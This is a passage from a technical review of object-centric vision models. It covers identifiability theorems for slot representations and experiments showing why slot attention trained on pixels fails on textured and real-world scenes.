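In the 2020 paper, Locatello and colleagues ran a very similar experiment with a different outcome. They also reduced slot attention to soft k-means with dot products, and FG-ARI on CLEVR6 fell from 98.8% to 75.5%. The experiments use different datasets and scores, but the features most likely explain the discrepancy. In 2020 the encoder was trained from scratch and had to learn, from pixel error alone, features that the module could group. DINO features already tend to be similar within an object, which leaves much less for the grouping step to do on Pascal VOC. The grouping method still matters, since k-means does noticeably worse on the same features.

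This makes the encoder at least as important as the slots for explaining how such a model discovers objects. The evidence is still limited to one dataset, one encoder and three runs. Joy and colleagues have not yet restored the learned parts one at a time to see what each contributes.

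## When can slots be proved to recover objects?

Suppose every image shows a red ball and a blue ball, each moving up and down in its own column, at heights $z_1$ and $z_2$. A model with two slots that each hold one number could store $z_1$ in one slot and $z_2$ in the other, or it could store the sum $z_1+z_2$ in one and the difference $z_1-z_2$ in the other. A decoder can work out both heights from the sum and the difference, so the reconstruction is perfect either way, but in the second case neither slot describes a single ball.

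For any scene, a model can reconstruct the image correctly without recovering the numbers that determine it, such as each object's position and colour. These numbers are the latents $z$, and the image is $x=f(z)$. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* that for any invertible function $v$, a model can store $v^{-1}(z)$ and decode with $f\circ v$. Its output is $f(v(v^{-1}(z)))=f(z)$, the correct image. Latents are identifiable if some further assumption excludes all of these alternatives except harmless ones, such as a different order of the slots.

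The further assumption can be about the latents or the decoder. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that assuming statistically independent latents is not enough if the decoder can be any nonlinear function. Independence is also false of most scenes, since a coffee cup makes a table more likely. The theorems in this section restrict the decoder instead.

Lachapelle and colleagues also showed that the problem arises in actual training. They trained two kinds of autoencoder on small images of two balls that moved freely but never overlapped. One had an unrestricted decoder, while the other's decoder drew a separate picture from each half of the latents and added the two. Both reconstructed the images about equally well, with errors of 0.02 and 0.03. They measured how well each ball's position could be predicted from its own part of the latents, and the unrestricted model scored 53.9 out of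 100, compared with 92.2 for the restricted one.

### Compositionality and irreducibility

In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved the first identifiability theorem for slots. They assume that an image has $K$ true slots, $z=(z_1,\dots,z_K)$, with $M$ numbers each, and that $f$ is a diffeomorphism, meaning a smooth function with a smooth inverse. Two conditions on $f$ define an object.

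The first, compositionality, requires each pixel to depend on at most one slot. Let $I_k(z)$ be the set of pixels that change when slot $k$ changes slightly:

$$I_k(z)=\left\{n : \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_k}(z)\neq 0\right\}, \qquad I_k(z)\cap I_j(z)=\varnothing \ \text{ for } k\neq j.$$

The condition is local, meaning that a pixel can depend on the cup in one scene and on the book in another, but never on both in the same scene.

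Compositionality alone would allow one slot to contain two unrelated objects. The second condition, irreducibility, excludes this by requiring the pixels of one object to share information. The Jacobian of $f$ is the table of its partial derivatives, with a row for each pixel and a column for each latent. Let $J_S$ be the rows for a set of pixels $S$. The rank of $J_S$ counts the independent ways in which the latents can change those pixels. For every division of an object's pixels into two non-empty parts $S_1$ and $S_2$, irreducibility requires

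$$\operatorname{rank} J_{S_1\cup S_2} < \operatorname{rank} J_{S_1}+\operatorname{rank} J_{S_2}.$$

Describing the two parts separately takes more numbers than describing them together. The front and back halves of a car meet this condition because one position determines where both are.

The goal is slot identifiability. An encoder $\hat g$ that outputs learned slots $\hat z=\hat g(f(z))$ has this property if, for every true slot $k$, there is exactly one learned slot $j$ and a diffeomorphism $h_k$ such that

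$$\hat z_j = h_k(z_k)\quad\text{for all } z.$$

Each learned slot then contains everything about one object and nothing about the others. The slots can be in any order, and each can encode its information in any form, so a model may store a position in metres or in inches.

Let $f$ be a compositional, irreducible diffeomorphism. If the encoder $\hat g$ is also a diffeomorphism and its inverse (the decoder) is compositional, then $\hat g$ achieves slot identifiability. The objects may be statistically dependent in any way, provided every combination of latents can occur.

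### A two-object example

Take a strip of six pixels with two objects, each covering three pixels and having two latents. Object 1 has latents $a$ and $b$ and gives its pixels the values $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. Object 2 does the same with $c$ and $d$. The Jacobian, with columns in the order $a,b,c,d$, is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The non-zero entries form two blocks, one for each object, so the strip is compositional. It is also irreducible, because object 1's three rows have rank 2, but splitting them into one row and two rows always gives ranks that add up to 3.

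A wrong model might put $a$ and $c$ in one slot and $b$ and $d$ in the other. It can reconstruct the strip perfectly, but the third pixel, $a+b$, depends on both slots, so the decoder is not compositional and the theorem excludes the model. If we delete the third and sixth pixels, each remaining pixel depends on only one slot, so the wrong model satisfies every condition on the decoder. The theorem does not apply to this shorter strip, which is reducible because $a$ and $b$ now affect separate pixels.

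In a real image the blocks move with the objects, so the order of rows that reveals them changes from scene to scene.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof counts the ranks of sets of pixels. Any set has the same rank under the true and learned latents because both are invertible descriptions of the same images. Compositionality implies that all the pixels of one slot together have rank $M$, that any subset of them has rank at most $M$, and that ranks add up across pixels from different slots.

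Suppose a learned slot draws pixels from two objects, A and B. If it draws all of A and some of B, those pixels have rank greater than $M$, but one slot can supply at most $M$. If it draws only part of A, other learned slots must draw the rest. Because different slots draw the two parts, the rank of A is the sum of their ranks. By irreducibility this sum is greater than $M$, but A has rank exactly $M$. Both cases lead to contradictions, so each learned slot draws exactly one object. Brady and colleagues then show that no other slot can store information about A without using it to draw, because that slot has no spare dimensions.

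The last step requires the model to have exactly as many latent dimensions as the scene, and most models have more. The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction of every possible image. It does not show that training reaches such a solution, or that a model with a small remaining error is close to slot identifiability. For example, the slot attention run that divided Tetrominoes into stripes had not reached the optimum. "Object" here means a slot in the process that forms the image, and the theorem does not establish whether an intervention in the environment could move it separately.

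### What the 2023 experiments tested

To test the theorem, Brady and colleagues needed a measure of how far a decoder is from compositional. Their compositional contrast multiplies, at each pixel, the sensitivities to every pair of slots:

$$C_{\text{comp}}(\hat f,z)=\sum_{n}\sum_{k<j}\left\|\frac{\partial \hat f_n}{\partial z_k}(z)\right\|\left\|\frac{\partial \hat f_n}{\partial z_j}(z)\right\|.$$

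The contrast is zero exactly when no pixel depends on more than one slot. In one experiment, 180 small networks were trained on artificial vectors with two, three or five slots, with varying penalties on both reconstruction error and the contrast. Networks that reached low values of both recovered the true slots, and those with a high contrast did worse. The result also held when the slots were correlated.

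They next trained slot attention, MONet and a simple additive autoencoder on images of two to four flat shapes. None of these models was trained with a direct penalty on the contrast, which would take a lot of computation on images because it involves derivatives of the decoder. Even so, models with a lower contrast and a lower reconstruction error generally had better slots. This suggests their designs already favour compositional decoders, though the evidence comes from one simple dataset.

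The experiment also showed that spare capacity can let slots hold some information about other objects. Each slot had 16 numbers, while each object had only five properties. Brady and colleagues suspect that the decoder ignores this extra information. If so, mask scores would not reveal that the slots contain it.

### Combinations that training never showed

The 2023 theorem assumes that training covers every combination of objects. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, also 2023) assumes only that each object appears in each of its possible states. A model might see red squares in some images and blue triangles in others, but never both in the same image. The paper's result also places one requirement on the decoder and one on the encoder.

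The decoder has to be additive, meaning that it draws each slot separately and adds the pictures:

$$\hat f(\hat z)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\varphi_k(\hat z_k).$$

The picture $\varphi_k(\hat z_k)$ does not depend on the other slots, so if the decoder draws a slot correctly in one combination, it also draws that slot correctly in a new one.

The encoder could still fail on the new images. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore train it on recombinations of its own slots. They encode two training images, build a new set of slots $z'$ by picking each slot at random from one image or the other, decode $z'$ into a new image, and encode that image again. The compositional consistency loss measures whether the same slots come back:

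$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\hat g(\hat f(z'))-z'\right\|^2\right].$$

Slot identifiability extends to all combinations if this loss and the reconstruction error are both zero, and the decoder is additive and is compositional on the training images. The true $f$ must still be compositional and irreducible, and the training latents must form a convex region, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

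Ordinary slot attention does not meet the additivity requirement, because the softmax in its decoder makes each slot's mask depend on all the others. Wiedemer and colleagues replaced the softmax with a separate function for each slot, then added the other changes one at a time. The images showed two non-overlapping shapes on a black background. The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit.

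| Version of slot attention | Object properties from slots, seen combinations | Object properties from slots, new combinations | Reconstruction, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Also consistency loss | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Also fixed starting slots | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Additivity made almost no difference to the whole model until the consistency loss also corrected the encoder. Fixed starting slots helped because random ones make it harder for the encoder to return the same slots each time. In richer scenes, picking slots at random could produce nonsense, such as an image with two backgrounds. Wiedemer and colleagues expect the method would need a better way to choose slots for these scenes.

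In concurrent work, Lachapelle and colleagues showed that additivity can also replace the condition that each pixel depends on one slot, provided each object's picture is "sufficiently nonlinear", meaning that at every point the first and second derivatives of all the objects' pictures are linearly independent. The six-pixel strip does not meet this requirement because it is linear, so any invertible mixture of $a,b,c,d$ gives another additive decoder that reconstructs it perfectly. In an experiment with balls that moved only vertically, they left out every image with both balls in the upper half. On those images, the additive model scored 89.5 for recovering the heights, compared with 73.7 for the unrestricted model.

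None of these results covers new combinations of properties within one object, such as a familiar shape in a colour it never had in training. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (Montero, Bowers and Malhotra, 2024) tested slot attention on such combinations. The model redrew a pill shape well in new colours but was worse at a heart shape in new rotations. The success with colour shows that a model can sometimes generalise where no theorem guarantees it, though each test used only one random seed.

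### Letting objects interact

Compositional and additive decoders allow objects little effect on each other's appearance. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) propose a weaker principle, that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. They measure complexity by derivatives. For $n\ge 1$, two slots have at most $n$th-order interaction if every partial derivative of order $n+1$ that involves latents from both slots is zero. Compositionality is the case $n=0$, where no pixel depends on both slots. Additivity is the case $n=1$, where $\partial^2 f/\partial z_i\,\partial z_j=0$ for latents $i$ and $j$ in different slots.

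In general, such a function has the form

$$f(z)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} f^k(z_k)+\sum_{|\alpha|\le n} c_\alpha z^\alpha,$$

where each $z^\alpha$ is a product of latents from different slots, with at most $n$ factors, and $c_\alpha$ is a constant for each pixel. Brady and colleagues proved their theorems for $n=0$, 1 and 2, and conjecture that they hold for larger $n$.

The new case, $n=2$, is a narrow extension that permits products of one latent from one slot and one from another. For example, a lamp of variable brightness could shine on a card of variable shade, since the light from the card is the product of brightness and shade. If the card can also slide, a pixel's value depends on the card's position in a more complicated way, and multiplying that by the lamp's brightness generally gives a function that this case doesn't permit.

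It also requires more of each object. However we divide a slot's latents into two groups, the groups must have an interaction of order $n+1$ at every point, even after a linear change of coordinates. The six-pixel strip meets this requirement at $n=0$ but not at $n=1$. The theorem also needs a technical condition that prevents the derivatives of different slots from being redundant.

Brady and colleagues enforced these conditions only approximately. They used a transformer decoder and added two penalties, one on pixels that depend on several slots (the interaction penalty) and one on the amount of information in the latents. On CLEVR6, this model grouped pixels into objects about as well as slot attention with a spatial broadcast decoder (96.5 versus 97.0 on a version of ARI that assigns each pixel to the slot that affects it most). It also drew the reflections of objects in one another,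 which the broadcast decoder could not. Most of the improvement in grouping came from the information penalty. A model with only that penalty scored 96.6, compared with 92.7 for a model with neither penalty and 79.2 for one with only the interaction penalty. This fits the role of limited capacity in the 2023 proof.

A follow-up paper, *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025), describes this family of functions as the largest known to allow identification on new combinations. It also explains why the theorems constrain decoders and not encoders. The constraint on a decoder is the same everywhere, so a designer can build it in, but the matching constraint on an encoder depends on the shape of the set of possible images, including those not seen in training.

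The paper tested this with photorealistic rendered images of animals. Encoders trained with labels were nearly perfect on familiar pairings of animal and background but almost never right on new ones. On new pairs of animals that never overlapped, accuracy was at least 95.9%, perhaps because that case is close to $n=0$. For autoencoders, training on recombined slots (the same idea as compositional consistency) greatly improved accuracy on new backgrounds, and searching for the slots whose decoded image best matched the input improved it further. These autoencoders did not use slot attention, because without labels it separated the objects inconsistently.

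### Everyday scenes that break the assumptions

| Assumption | A scene that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Each pixel depends on one slot | A book behind tinted glass: the glass and the book both affect the same pixels |
| | A cup's shadow on a table: the shaded pixels depend on the cup's position and the table's colour |
| | A mug reflected in a steel kettle |
| | A cup in front of a book: pixels along the cup's edge blend the two |
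| An object's pixels share information | A chess set that people count as one object, although each piece can move and change colour separately |
| The image determines the latents | A ball completely hidden behind a box |
| | Two identical cups: swapping their latents gives the same image |
| Latents vary continuously | A bowl that contains either an apple or a banana, with nothing in between |
| Latents can vary separately | A lid that never leaves its pot |
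| The number of slots is fixed | People walking in and out of a room |

A reflection in a shop window adds light to whatever is behind the glass, so an additive decoder can represent it even though two slots affect the same pixel. Tinted glass multiplies light instead. Lachapelle and colleagues note that their theorem still applies if a known, reversible function turns a sum into the image. Taking logarithms turns products into sums, so a stack of coloured filters on a light box could qualify. Neither approach works when a scene contains both kinds of effect, as most rooms do. Smoke is harder still, because it mixes with the background over large areas.

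Occlusion is the most common problem. Well inside the cup's outline, each pixel depends only on the cup, so compositionality fails only along the edge. But an additive decoder cannot remove the book's contribution where the cup covers it. The products allowed at $n=2$ do not generally solve this either, because whether the cup covers a given pixel is not a simple polynomial in the cup's position. The softmax masks in ordinary slot attention can represent occlusion, but they also make its decoder non-additive, so the additive theorems do not apply.

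Identical objects are more of a problem for the theory than for the models. The theorems treat the latents as an ordered list, but identical cups in a real scene have no natural order. In 2023, Brady and colleagues expected that they could adapt their result to unordered slots, but they left this for later work.

When a ball is completely hidden, the image contains no information about its colour. Wu (2026) proves in *Beyond ICA* that some latent models remain identifiable even when several sets of latents produce the same image and the decoder is discontinuous. The proof assumes that the latents come from a mixture of Gaussian distributions and that the decoder is affine (linear plus a constant shift) within each of several regions. It recovers the decoder and the overall distribution of the latents, but not the colour of a particular hidden ball. Even the decoder and distribution are recovered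 only up to one affine map of all the latents together. Replacing two heights by their sum and difference is such a map, so this result does not by itself separate the balls.

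## Why do slots trained on pixels fail in textured and cluttered scenes?

Slot attention separates the objects in CLEVR almost perfectly, but every object there has a single colour. It usually fails on photographs and on rendered objects with realistic surfaces, largely because it is trained to reduce squared pixel error. That error drops quickly when each slot covers a region of one colour, and in most real scenes such regions are not objects.

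### Why grouping by colour is cheap

An image shows two balls of 100 pixels each on a black background. One ball is red, and the other is half red and half blue. Colours are written (red, green, blue) with values from 0 to 1, so red is (1, 0, 0) and blue is (0, 0, 1). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a slot can store an outline and only one colour. The best colour for a region is then the average colour of its pixels.

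With one slot per ball, the red ball is reconstructed correctly but the two-coloured ball comes out purple, (0.5, 0, 0.5). Each of its pixels is wrong by 0.5 in two channels, giving a squared error of 0.5 per pixel and 50 in total. If one slot instead covers everything red and the other covers the blue half, the error is 0. With a third slot, the error is also 0 if the red ball, the red half and the blue half each have their own slot. Grouping by colour can therefore merge parts of different objects or split a single object, depending on how many slots there are.

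More generally, take two regions with $n_1$ and $n_2$ pixels and average colours $m_1$ and $m_2$. Giving each region its own slot, instead of one slot for both, lowers the squared error by

$$\Delta E=\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,\|m_1-m_2\|^2.$$

For the two halves of the ball this is $25\times 2=50$, as before. Texture within a region does not appear in the formula, because a slot with one colour cannot draw it, whether or not the region shares that slot with another. Separate slots therefore do not reduce the error for two objects with different patterns but the same average colour, and they reduce it only a little for a small object, even if its colour stands out. Minimising this error over all groupings is the same problem as k-means on the pixel colours.

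Real slots hold more than one colour. Each slot in the CLEVR model has 64 numbers, enough to describe two colours and the line between them, so one slot per ball can also reach zero error. Outlines matter too, since a ball plus half of another ball is harder to describe than a single disc. But Karazija and colleagues found that trained models still produce blurry or flat reconstructions of textured scenes, so treating each slot as holding one colour is a reasonable approximation there.

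Making the slots larger is not an obvious solution. *Reconstruction Bottlenecks in Object-Centric Generative Models* (2020) argues that most methods trained on reconstruction separate objects by relying on a limit on what each slot can draw. In models like AIR the limit is the glimpse size, and in several others it is a weak decoder. Texture makes this limit hard to set, because a slot large enough to describe one brick-patterned cube may also have room for several plain cubes.

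### Textured scenes in ClevrTex

Karazija and colleagues designed ClevrTex to test this. Each scene has 3 to 10 objects, as in CLEVR, and each object is a cube, a sphere, a cylinder or a monkey's head in one of three sizes. Every object and the background gets one of 60 materials made from photographs, such as forest floor, brickwork, fabric or woven metal. Some materials also change an object's shape by raising bumps or opening holes. The dataset has 50,000 images, including 40,000 for training.

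Several variants change one aspect of these scenes at a time. Karazija and colleagues trained new models for PlainBG, VarBG and GrassBG, and used Camo and OOD ("out of distribution") to test the models they had already trained on ClevrTex. The table gives slot attention's scores in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs where they report one.

| Dataset | Objects | Background | FG-ARI | mIoU |
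|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | Plain colours | Plain grey | 95.9 | 36.6 ± 24.8 |
| ClevrTex | Varied materials | Varied materials | 62.4 | 22.6 ± 2.1 |
| PlainBG | Varied materials | Plain | 51.8 (doubtful) | 39.3 (doubtful) |
| VarBG | Plain colours | Varied materials | 89.8 | 62.6 |
| GrassBG | Varied materials | Always the same mossy grass | 43.6 | 12.9 |
| Camo | One material for the whole scene | Same as the objects | 57.5 | 19.8 ± 1.4 |
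| OOD | 25 new materials, four new shapes | New materials | 58.5 | 21.0 ± 1.6 |

(The PlainBG scores are doubtful because the published tables give identical numbers for SPAIR, including the reconstruction error. One of the two entries is probably a copying mistake.)

ClevrTex and VarBG both have textured backgrounds, but VarBG's objects have plain colours. Slot attention's mIoU is 62.6 on VarBG and 22.6 on ClevrTex, so the textures on the objects cause most of the failure on ClevrTex.

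VarBG has a higher mIoU than CLEVR, despite its harder background. This is probably because any slot can draw plain grey using very little of its capacity, so on CLEVR the slots often share the background between them. A detailed background takes more capacity to describe, so keeping it in one slot is more efficient. The CLEVR runs also varied a great deal, so their average is a poor guide to how a good run performs.

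Slot attention did worse on GrassBG, where the background is fixed, than on ClevrTex, where it varies, even though a model could memorise a fixed background. Its mIoU fell from 22.6 on ClevrTex to 12.9 on GrassBG, but without repeated runs it is hard to know how typical this is. GNM, which finds objects through glimpses and models the background separately, did better on GrassBG, with an mIoU of 53.2 compared with 42.3 on ClevrTex.

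In Camo, only lighting, shadows and perspective distinguish an object from its surroundings. Slot attention's mIoU was below 20, and Karazija and colleagues observed that models which partly worked on ClevrTex divided Camo scenes into lighter and darker parts. Slot attention's FG-ARI was only five points lower than on ClevrTex, but this does not show that it detected the camouflaged objects. Because objects are compact, FG-ARI can stay fairly high if each slot covers a patch of neighbouring pixels.

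The other models also did worse on ClevrTex. The modified SPAIR, which had the best mIoU on CLEVR, scored 0 because it drew only the background. The models that assign each pixel freely, including slot attention, mostly found regions of consistent colour, which matched objects only when the materials were simple. Large patterns and changes in lighting made them split both objects and backgrounds into pieces.

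### Four measures of difficulty

ClevrTex is still synthetic, and it changes many surface properties at once. In *Promising or Elusive?*, Yang and Yang (2022) tried to measure what makes real images difficult. They defined four factors, each scaled from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning a harder image.

Object colour gradient measures how much brightness changes within an object. If $O$ is the set of the object's pixels, leaving out its boundary, and $\nabla Y(p)$ is the change in brightness at pixel $p$, the factor is

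$$\frac{1}{255\,|O|}\sum_{p\in O}\|\nabla Y(p)\|.$$

Object shape concavity compares the object's mask $M$ with its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains it:

$$1-\frac{|M|}{|\mathrm{hull}(M)|}.$$

A disc scores about 0, and a chair with thin legs scores much higher.

The other two factors compare objects in the same image. Inter-object colour similarity uses the average colour $c_i$ of each object, on a scale from 0 to 255. Inter-object shape variation really measures size, through the diagonal $d_i$ of each object's bounding box. With a bar for the average over all pairs of objects, they are

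$$1-\frac{\overline{\|c_i-c_j\|}}{255\sqrt{3}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\overline{|d_i-d_j|}}{255\sqrt{2}}.$$

In the example above, the red ball and the two-coloured ball have a colour similarity of 0.59. If the second ball were entirely blue, the similarity would be 0.18. The distance between average colours also determined how much the error fell when two regions had separate slots.

Yang and Yang chose these four from more than ten candidates because they best distinguished synthetic images from real ones. Synthetic objects had more uniform colours and more convex shapes, while objects in real images were closer to each other in average colour and varied more in size. Some plausible alternatives, such as the number of different colours in an object, did not differ clearly between the two.

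### Failure on real objects

For the main experiment, Yang and Yang trained more than 130 models from scratch on six datasets and variants of them. Three datasets were synthetic: dSprites (flat shapes), Tetris (block shapes) and CLEVR. The other three used real images: YCB (household objects filmed for robotics research), ScanNet (indoor rooms) and COCO. Each dataset had about 10,000 training images of 128 × 128 pixels, with 2 to 6 objects on a black background. In the real images, they used human annotations to black out everything except the objects.

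A predicted mask counted as correct if its IoU with a true mask was above 0.5. The table gives average precision (AP) in percent, which combines the share of predicted masks that are correct with the share of true objects they find. Mask R-CNN, included for comparison, is a supervised model that had already been trained on COCO's labelled masks.

| Model | dSprites | Tetris | CLEVR | YCB | ScanNet | COCO |
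|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | 45.4 | 25.2 | 46.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| MONet | 69.7 | 85.9 | 39.0 | 3.1 | 24.8 | 11.8 |
| IODINE | 92.9 | 52.2 | 82.8 | 1.8 | 10.1 | 4.0 |
| Slot attention | 92.8 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | 98.4 | 99.8 | 98.2 | 62.9 | 41.4 | 46.0 |

Slot attention had the best or nearly the best score among the unsupervised models on each synthetic dataset, and the worst on COCO, where it found only about 7% of the objects. It could often locate an object roughly but not recover its shape. Mask R-CNN's scores show that the small images still contained enough information for a model trained with labels to find many of the objects.

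### Changing one property at a time

A difference between two datasets does not show which property causes the failure. Yang and Yang therefore edited the real images to remove the four factors, separately and in combination, and trained new models on each edited version. They made four kinds of edit:

- **Flat colour:** every pixel in an object takes the object's average colour.
- **Convex shapes:** each object expands to fill its convex hull, with its own pixels filling the gaps.
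- **Distinct textures:** each object in an image gets a different one of six blotchy textures, chosen for their different colours.
- **Equal sizes:** each object grows or shrinks towards the dataset's average size.

The table shows slot attention's average precision after the main combinations.

| Edits | YCB | ScanNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Flat colour | 39.2 | 5.7 (doubtful) | 7.2 |
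| Convex shapes | 19.1 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Distinct textures | 64.6 | 20.5 | 31.8 |
| Equal sizes | 28.9 | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Flat colour and convex shapes | 39.1 | 22.5 | 20.3 |
| Distinct textures and equal sizes | 76.8 | 47.3 | 34.5 |
| All except equal sizes | 65.9 | 60.2 | 51.8 |
| All except distinct textures | 58.1 | 50.5 | 20.2 |
| All except flat colour | 88.6 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| All four | 92.0 | 62.7 | 83.7 |

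(The ScanNet result for flat colour repeats the unedited scores on every metric, which also looks like a copying mistake. When Yang and Yang combined flat colour with distinct textures, each object took the average colour of its new texture.)

Colour matters most for slot attention, especially the difference in colour between objects. Distinct textures gave the largest improvement of any single edit on all three datasets. Shape and size had smaller effects on their own but mattered more once the colours were easier to tell apart. On COCO, adding convex shapes to distinct textures raised the score from 31.8 to 67.4.

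With all four edits, slot attention scored 92.0 on YCB and 83.7 on COCO, close to its scores of 92 to 94 on the synthetic datasets. Yang and Yang's conclusion that performance returns to the synthetic level is roughly right for these two datasets, but not for ScanNet, where the score was only 62.7, with a standard deviation of 25.4 over three runs. At least one of those runs probably went badly, since the version without flat colour reached 82.6.

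The objects in that version still have textures, which shows that slot attention could handle texture well when the objects had different average colours, simple shapes and similar sizes. This fits the formula for $\Delta E$, in which texture within a region does not affect the gain from separating it. Flattening the colours still helped on YCB when it was the only edit, perhaps because a real package may have a white half and a red half, which makes it easier to split than an object with a blotchy texture, whose average colour is similar all over.

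The other models depend on the same properties to different degrees. For MONet, distinct textures alone raised average precision to between 80 and 87 on all three datasets, while convex shapes made little difference. On YCB and ScanNet, IODINE improved more with flat colour (76.8 and 64.4) than with distinct textures (32.4 and 33.2). AIR needed objects of similar size and never scored above 37 on any edited dataset. Yang and Yang found that, for MONet, flat colour mainly reduced the splitting of objects and distinct textures mainly reduced merging, the two errors in the ball example.

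These experiments help explain the failure but do not offer a way around it, because every edit used the true masks. Painting an object in one flat colour, for example, draws its correct outline into the image. The results show that models succeed when colour boundaries match object boundaries, which real scenes do not guarantee.

### Backgrounds and crowding

The black backgrounds removed another major difficulty. A longer version of the study, *Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-World Single Images* (Yang and Yang, 2024), restored the backgrounds and expanded the experiments to 12 datasets and more than 200 models. Slot attention's average precision was 0.0 on YCB, 1.8 on ScanNet and 0.0 on COCO, compared with 92.6 on CLEVR with its ordinary background. Even Mask R-CNN fell to 11.3 on COCO, so part of the drop reflects how hard these small, cluttered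 images are for any model.

The longer study adds three factors for backgrounds. Background colour gradient uses the same formula as for objects. Background–foreground colour similarity pairs background pixels with object pixels of very different colour and computes one minus the average distance between them, divided by $255\sqrt3$. A high value means that even these favourable pairs look alike. Background shape irregularity looks at the $N$ separate regions that the background surrounds, each of which may contain several touching objects. If region $i$ has area $A_i$, and the largest convex shape that fits inside it has area $C_i$, the factor is

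$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{C_i}{A_i}\right).$$

Yang and Yang again edited the images to remove each factor. They also measured how often a model found the background as a single region, with an IoU above 0.5.

| Edit to the background | Backgrounds found: YCB / ScanNet / COCO (%) | Average precision for objects: YCB / ScanNet / COCO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 / 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 1.8 / 0.0 |
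| Flat colour | 28.7 / 47.4 / 99.7 | 1.5 / 5.1 / 8.2 |
| Distinct texture | 93.8 / 83.6 / 88.1 | 19.8 / 12.9 / 2.1 |
| Simpler outline | 0.0 / 3.3 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 1.2 / 0.1 |

Slot attention easily finds a background with a distinct texture, but it still has difficulty separating the objects in front of it from each other. Object scores were slightly higher with the textured background than with a black one, which agrees with the VarBG result that a detailed background can be less of a problem than a plain one. Finding the foreground evidently does little to help these models divide it into objects.

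None of these tests isolates crowding. Every image had at most six objects, and for ScanNet and COCO, Yang and Yang also removed objects that covered less than 0.7% or more than 20% of the image. Many real scenes contain dozens of small objects that hide one another. The edited images show that appearance alone is enough to make slot attention fail, but they do not show how much more difficulty a crowded scene would add. (Object size and the number of slots have effects of their own, which matter for whether a slot holds a part or a whole object.)

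### Larger slots and separate masks

In *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures*, Papa, Winther and Dittadi (2022) found that changing the size of the latent space was not enough to improve segmentation, although larger slots should help if small slots cause the problem. They compared two models on existing datasets after giving the objects complex textures and keeping the true masks. To add the textures, they used neural style transfer, which repaints an image with the texture of another. The result fits the earlier argument about capacity.

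The decoder's structure mattered more. Papa and colleagues found that models separated objects better and learned more useful representations when a single module reconstructed both the shape and appearance of each object. Slot attention works this way, whereas MONet has a separate network for the masks.

On ClevrTex, MONet's FG-ARI was 36.7, compared with 62.4 for slot attention and 59.5 for IODINE. A possible reason is that MONet uses a separate mask network, which can outline a region of any shape without storing that shape in the slot. It can therefore group scattered patches of one colour without using more of the slot's capacity. Slot attention and IODINE use one decoder to produce both the mask and the appearance from the slot, so an irregular region takes up some of that limited capacity. This difference would also explain why MONet depended so heavily on colour and so little on shape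 in Yang and Yang's experiments.

Majellaro and colleagues (2025) take a related approach in *Explicitly Disentangled Representations in Object-Centric Learning*, storing shape and texture in separate sets of a slot's dimensions. They report better scores than their baseline in most cases, and their model can transfer a texture from one object to another.

Texture also makes it harder to choose a good model without labels. On their five simple datasets, Dittadi and colleagues found that models with lower reconstruction error generally had higher ARI and made it easier to predict object properties, so reconstruction error could serve as a rough guide when no masks were available. They report that in Papa's experiments with complex textures, ARI still predicted how useful the slots were but reconstruction error did not. On ClevrTex, GNM had the best mIoU (42.3) but one of the largest reconstruction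 errors (383), while MONet had the smallest error (146) but an mIoU of only 19.8. Karazija and colleagues suggest that leaving out confusing detail may help a model find objects.

### When the scene changes after training

Learning from textured images is a different problem from handling textures that first appear at test time. Dittadi and colleagues studied the second problem by training four models only on simple scenes and then altering the test images. Some changes gave a single object a new colour, a new shape or a texture from Hokusai's print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*. Others affected the whole scene, by covering part of it with a grey square, cropping and enlarging the centre, or including more objects than in training.

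| Change at test | Effect on segmentation | Effect on predicting object properties |
|---|---|---|
| New colour or shape for one object | Usually little | Often much worse for that object, little change for the others |
| New texture for one object | Moderate drop in some cases | Often much worse for that object, little change for the others |
| Grey square over part of the scene | Usually small | Generally worse |
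| More objects (CLEVR only) | Similar to the grey square | Generally worse |
| Cropped and enlarged image | Often a large drop | Generally worse |

Adding objects had little effect, which suggests that crowding alone is not a severe problem for these models when the objects are plain. Changing the texture looks much less harmful here than in the ClevrTex results, but only one object in each image changed, so the familiar objects kept the average score high.

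A slot could isolate an unfamiliar object correctly and still represent its properties badly. The networks that predicted colour, shape and other properties from the slots often failed on the altered object. Dittadi and colleagues then retrained these networks on slots from the altered images, leaving the object-centric models unchanged. Retraining should have restored the predictions if the slots still held the right information in an unfamiliar form. It brought no significant improvement for changes to one object and only a slight improvement for changes to the whole scene, so the encoder and slots had apparently lost some of the information. The unchanged objects were mostly unaffected, which supports one of the main reasons for using slots.

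All of these models learned from pixels alone, starting from random weights. Yang and Yang recommended also using object motion and features from networks pretrained on large image collections. Much of the field has since changed its training target accordingly. In models such as DINOSAUR, the slots reconstruct pretrained features instead of pixel colours.

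## How much do pretrained features help in real scenes?

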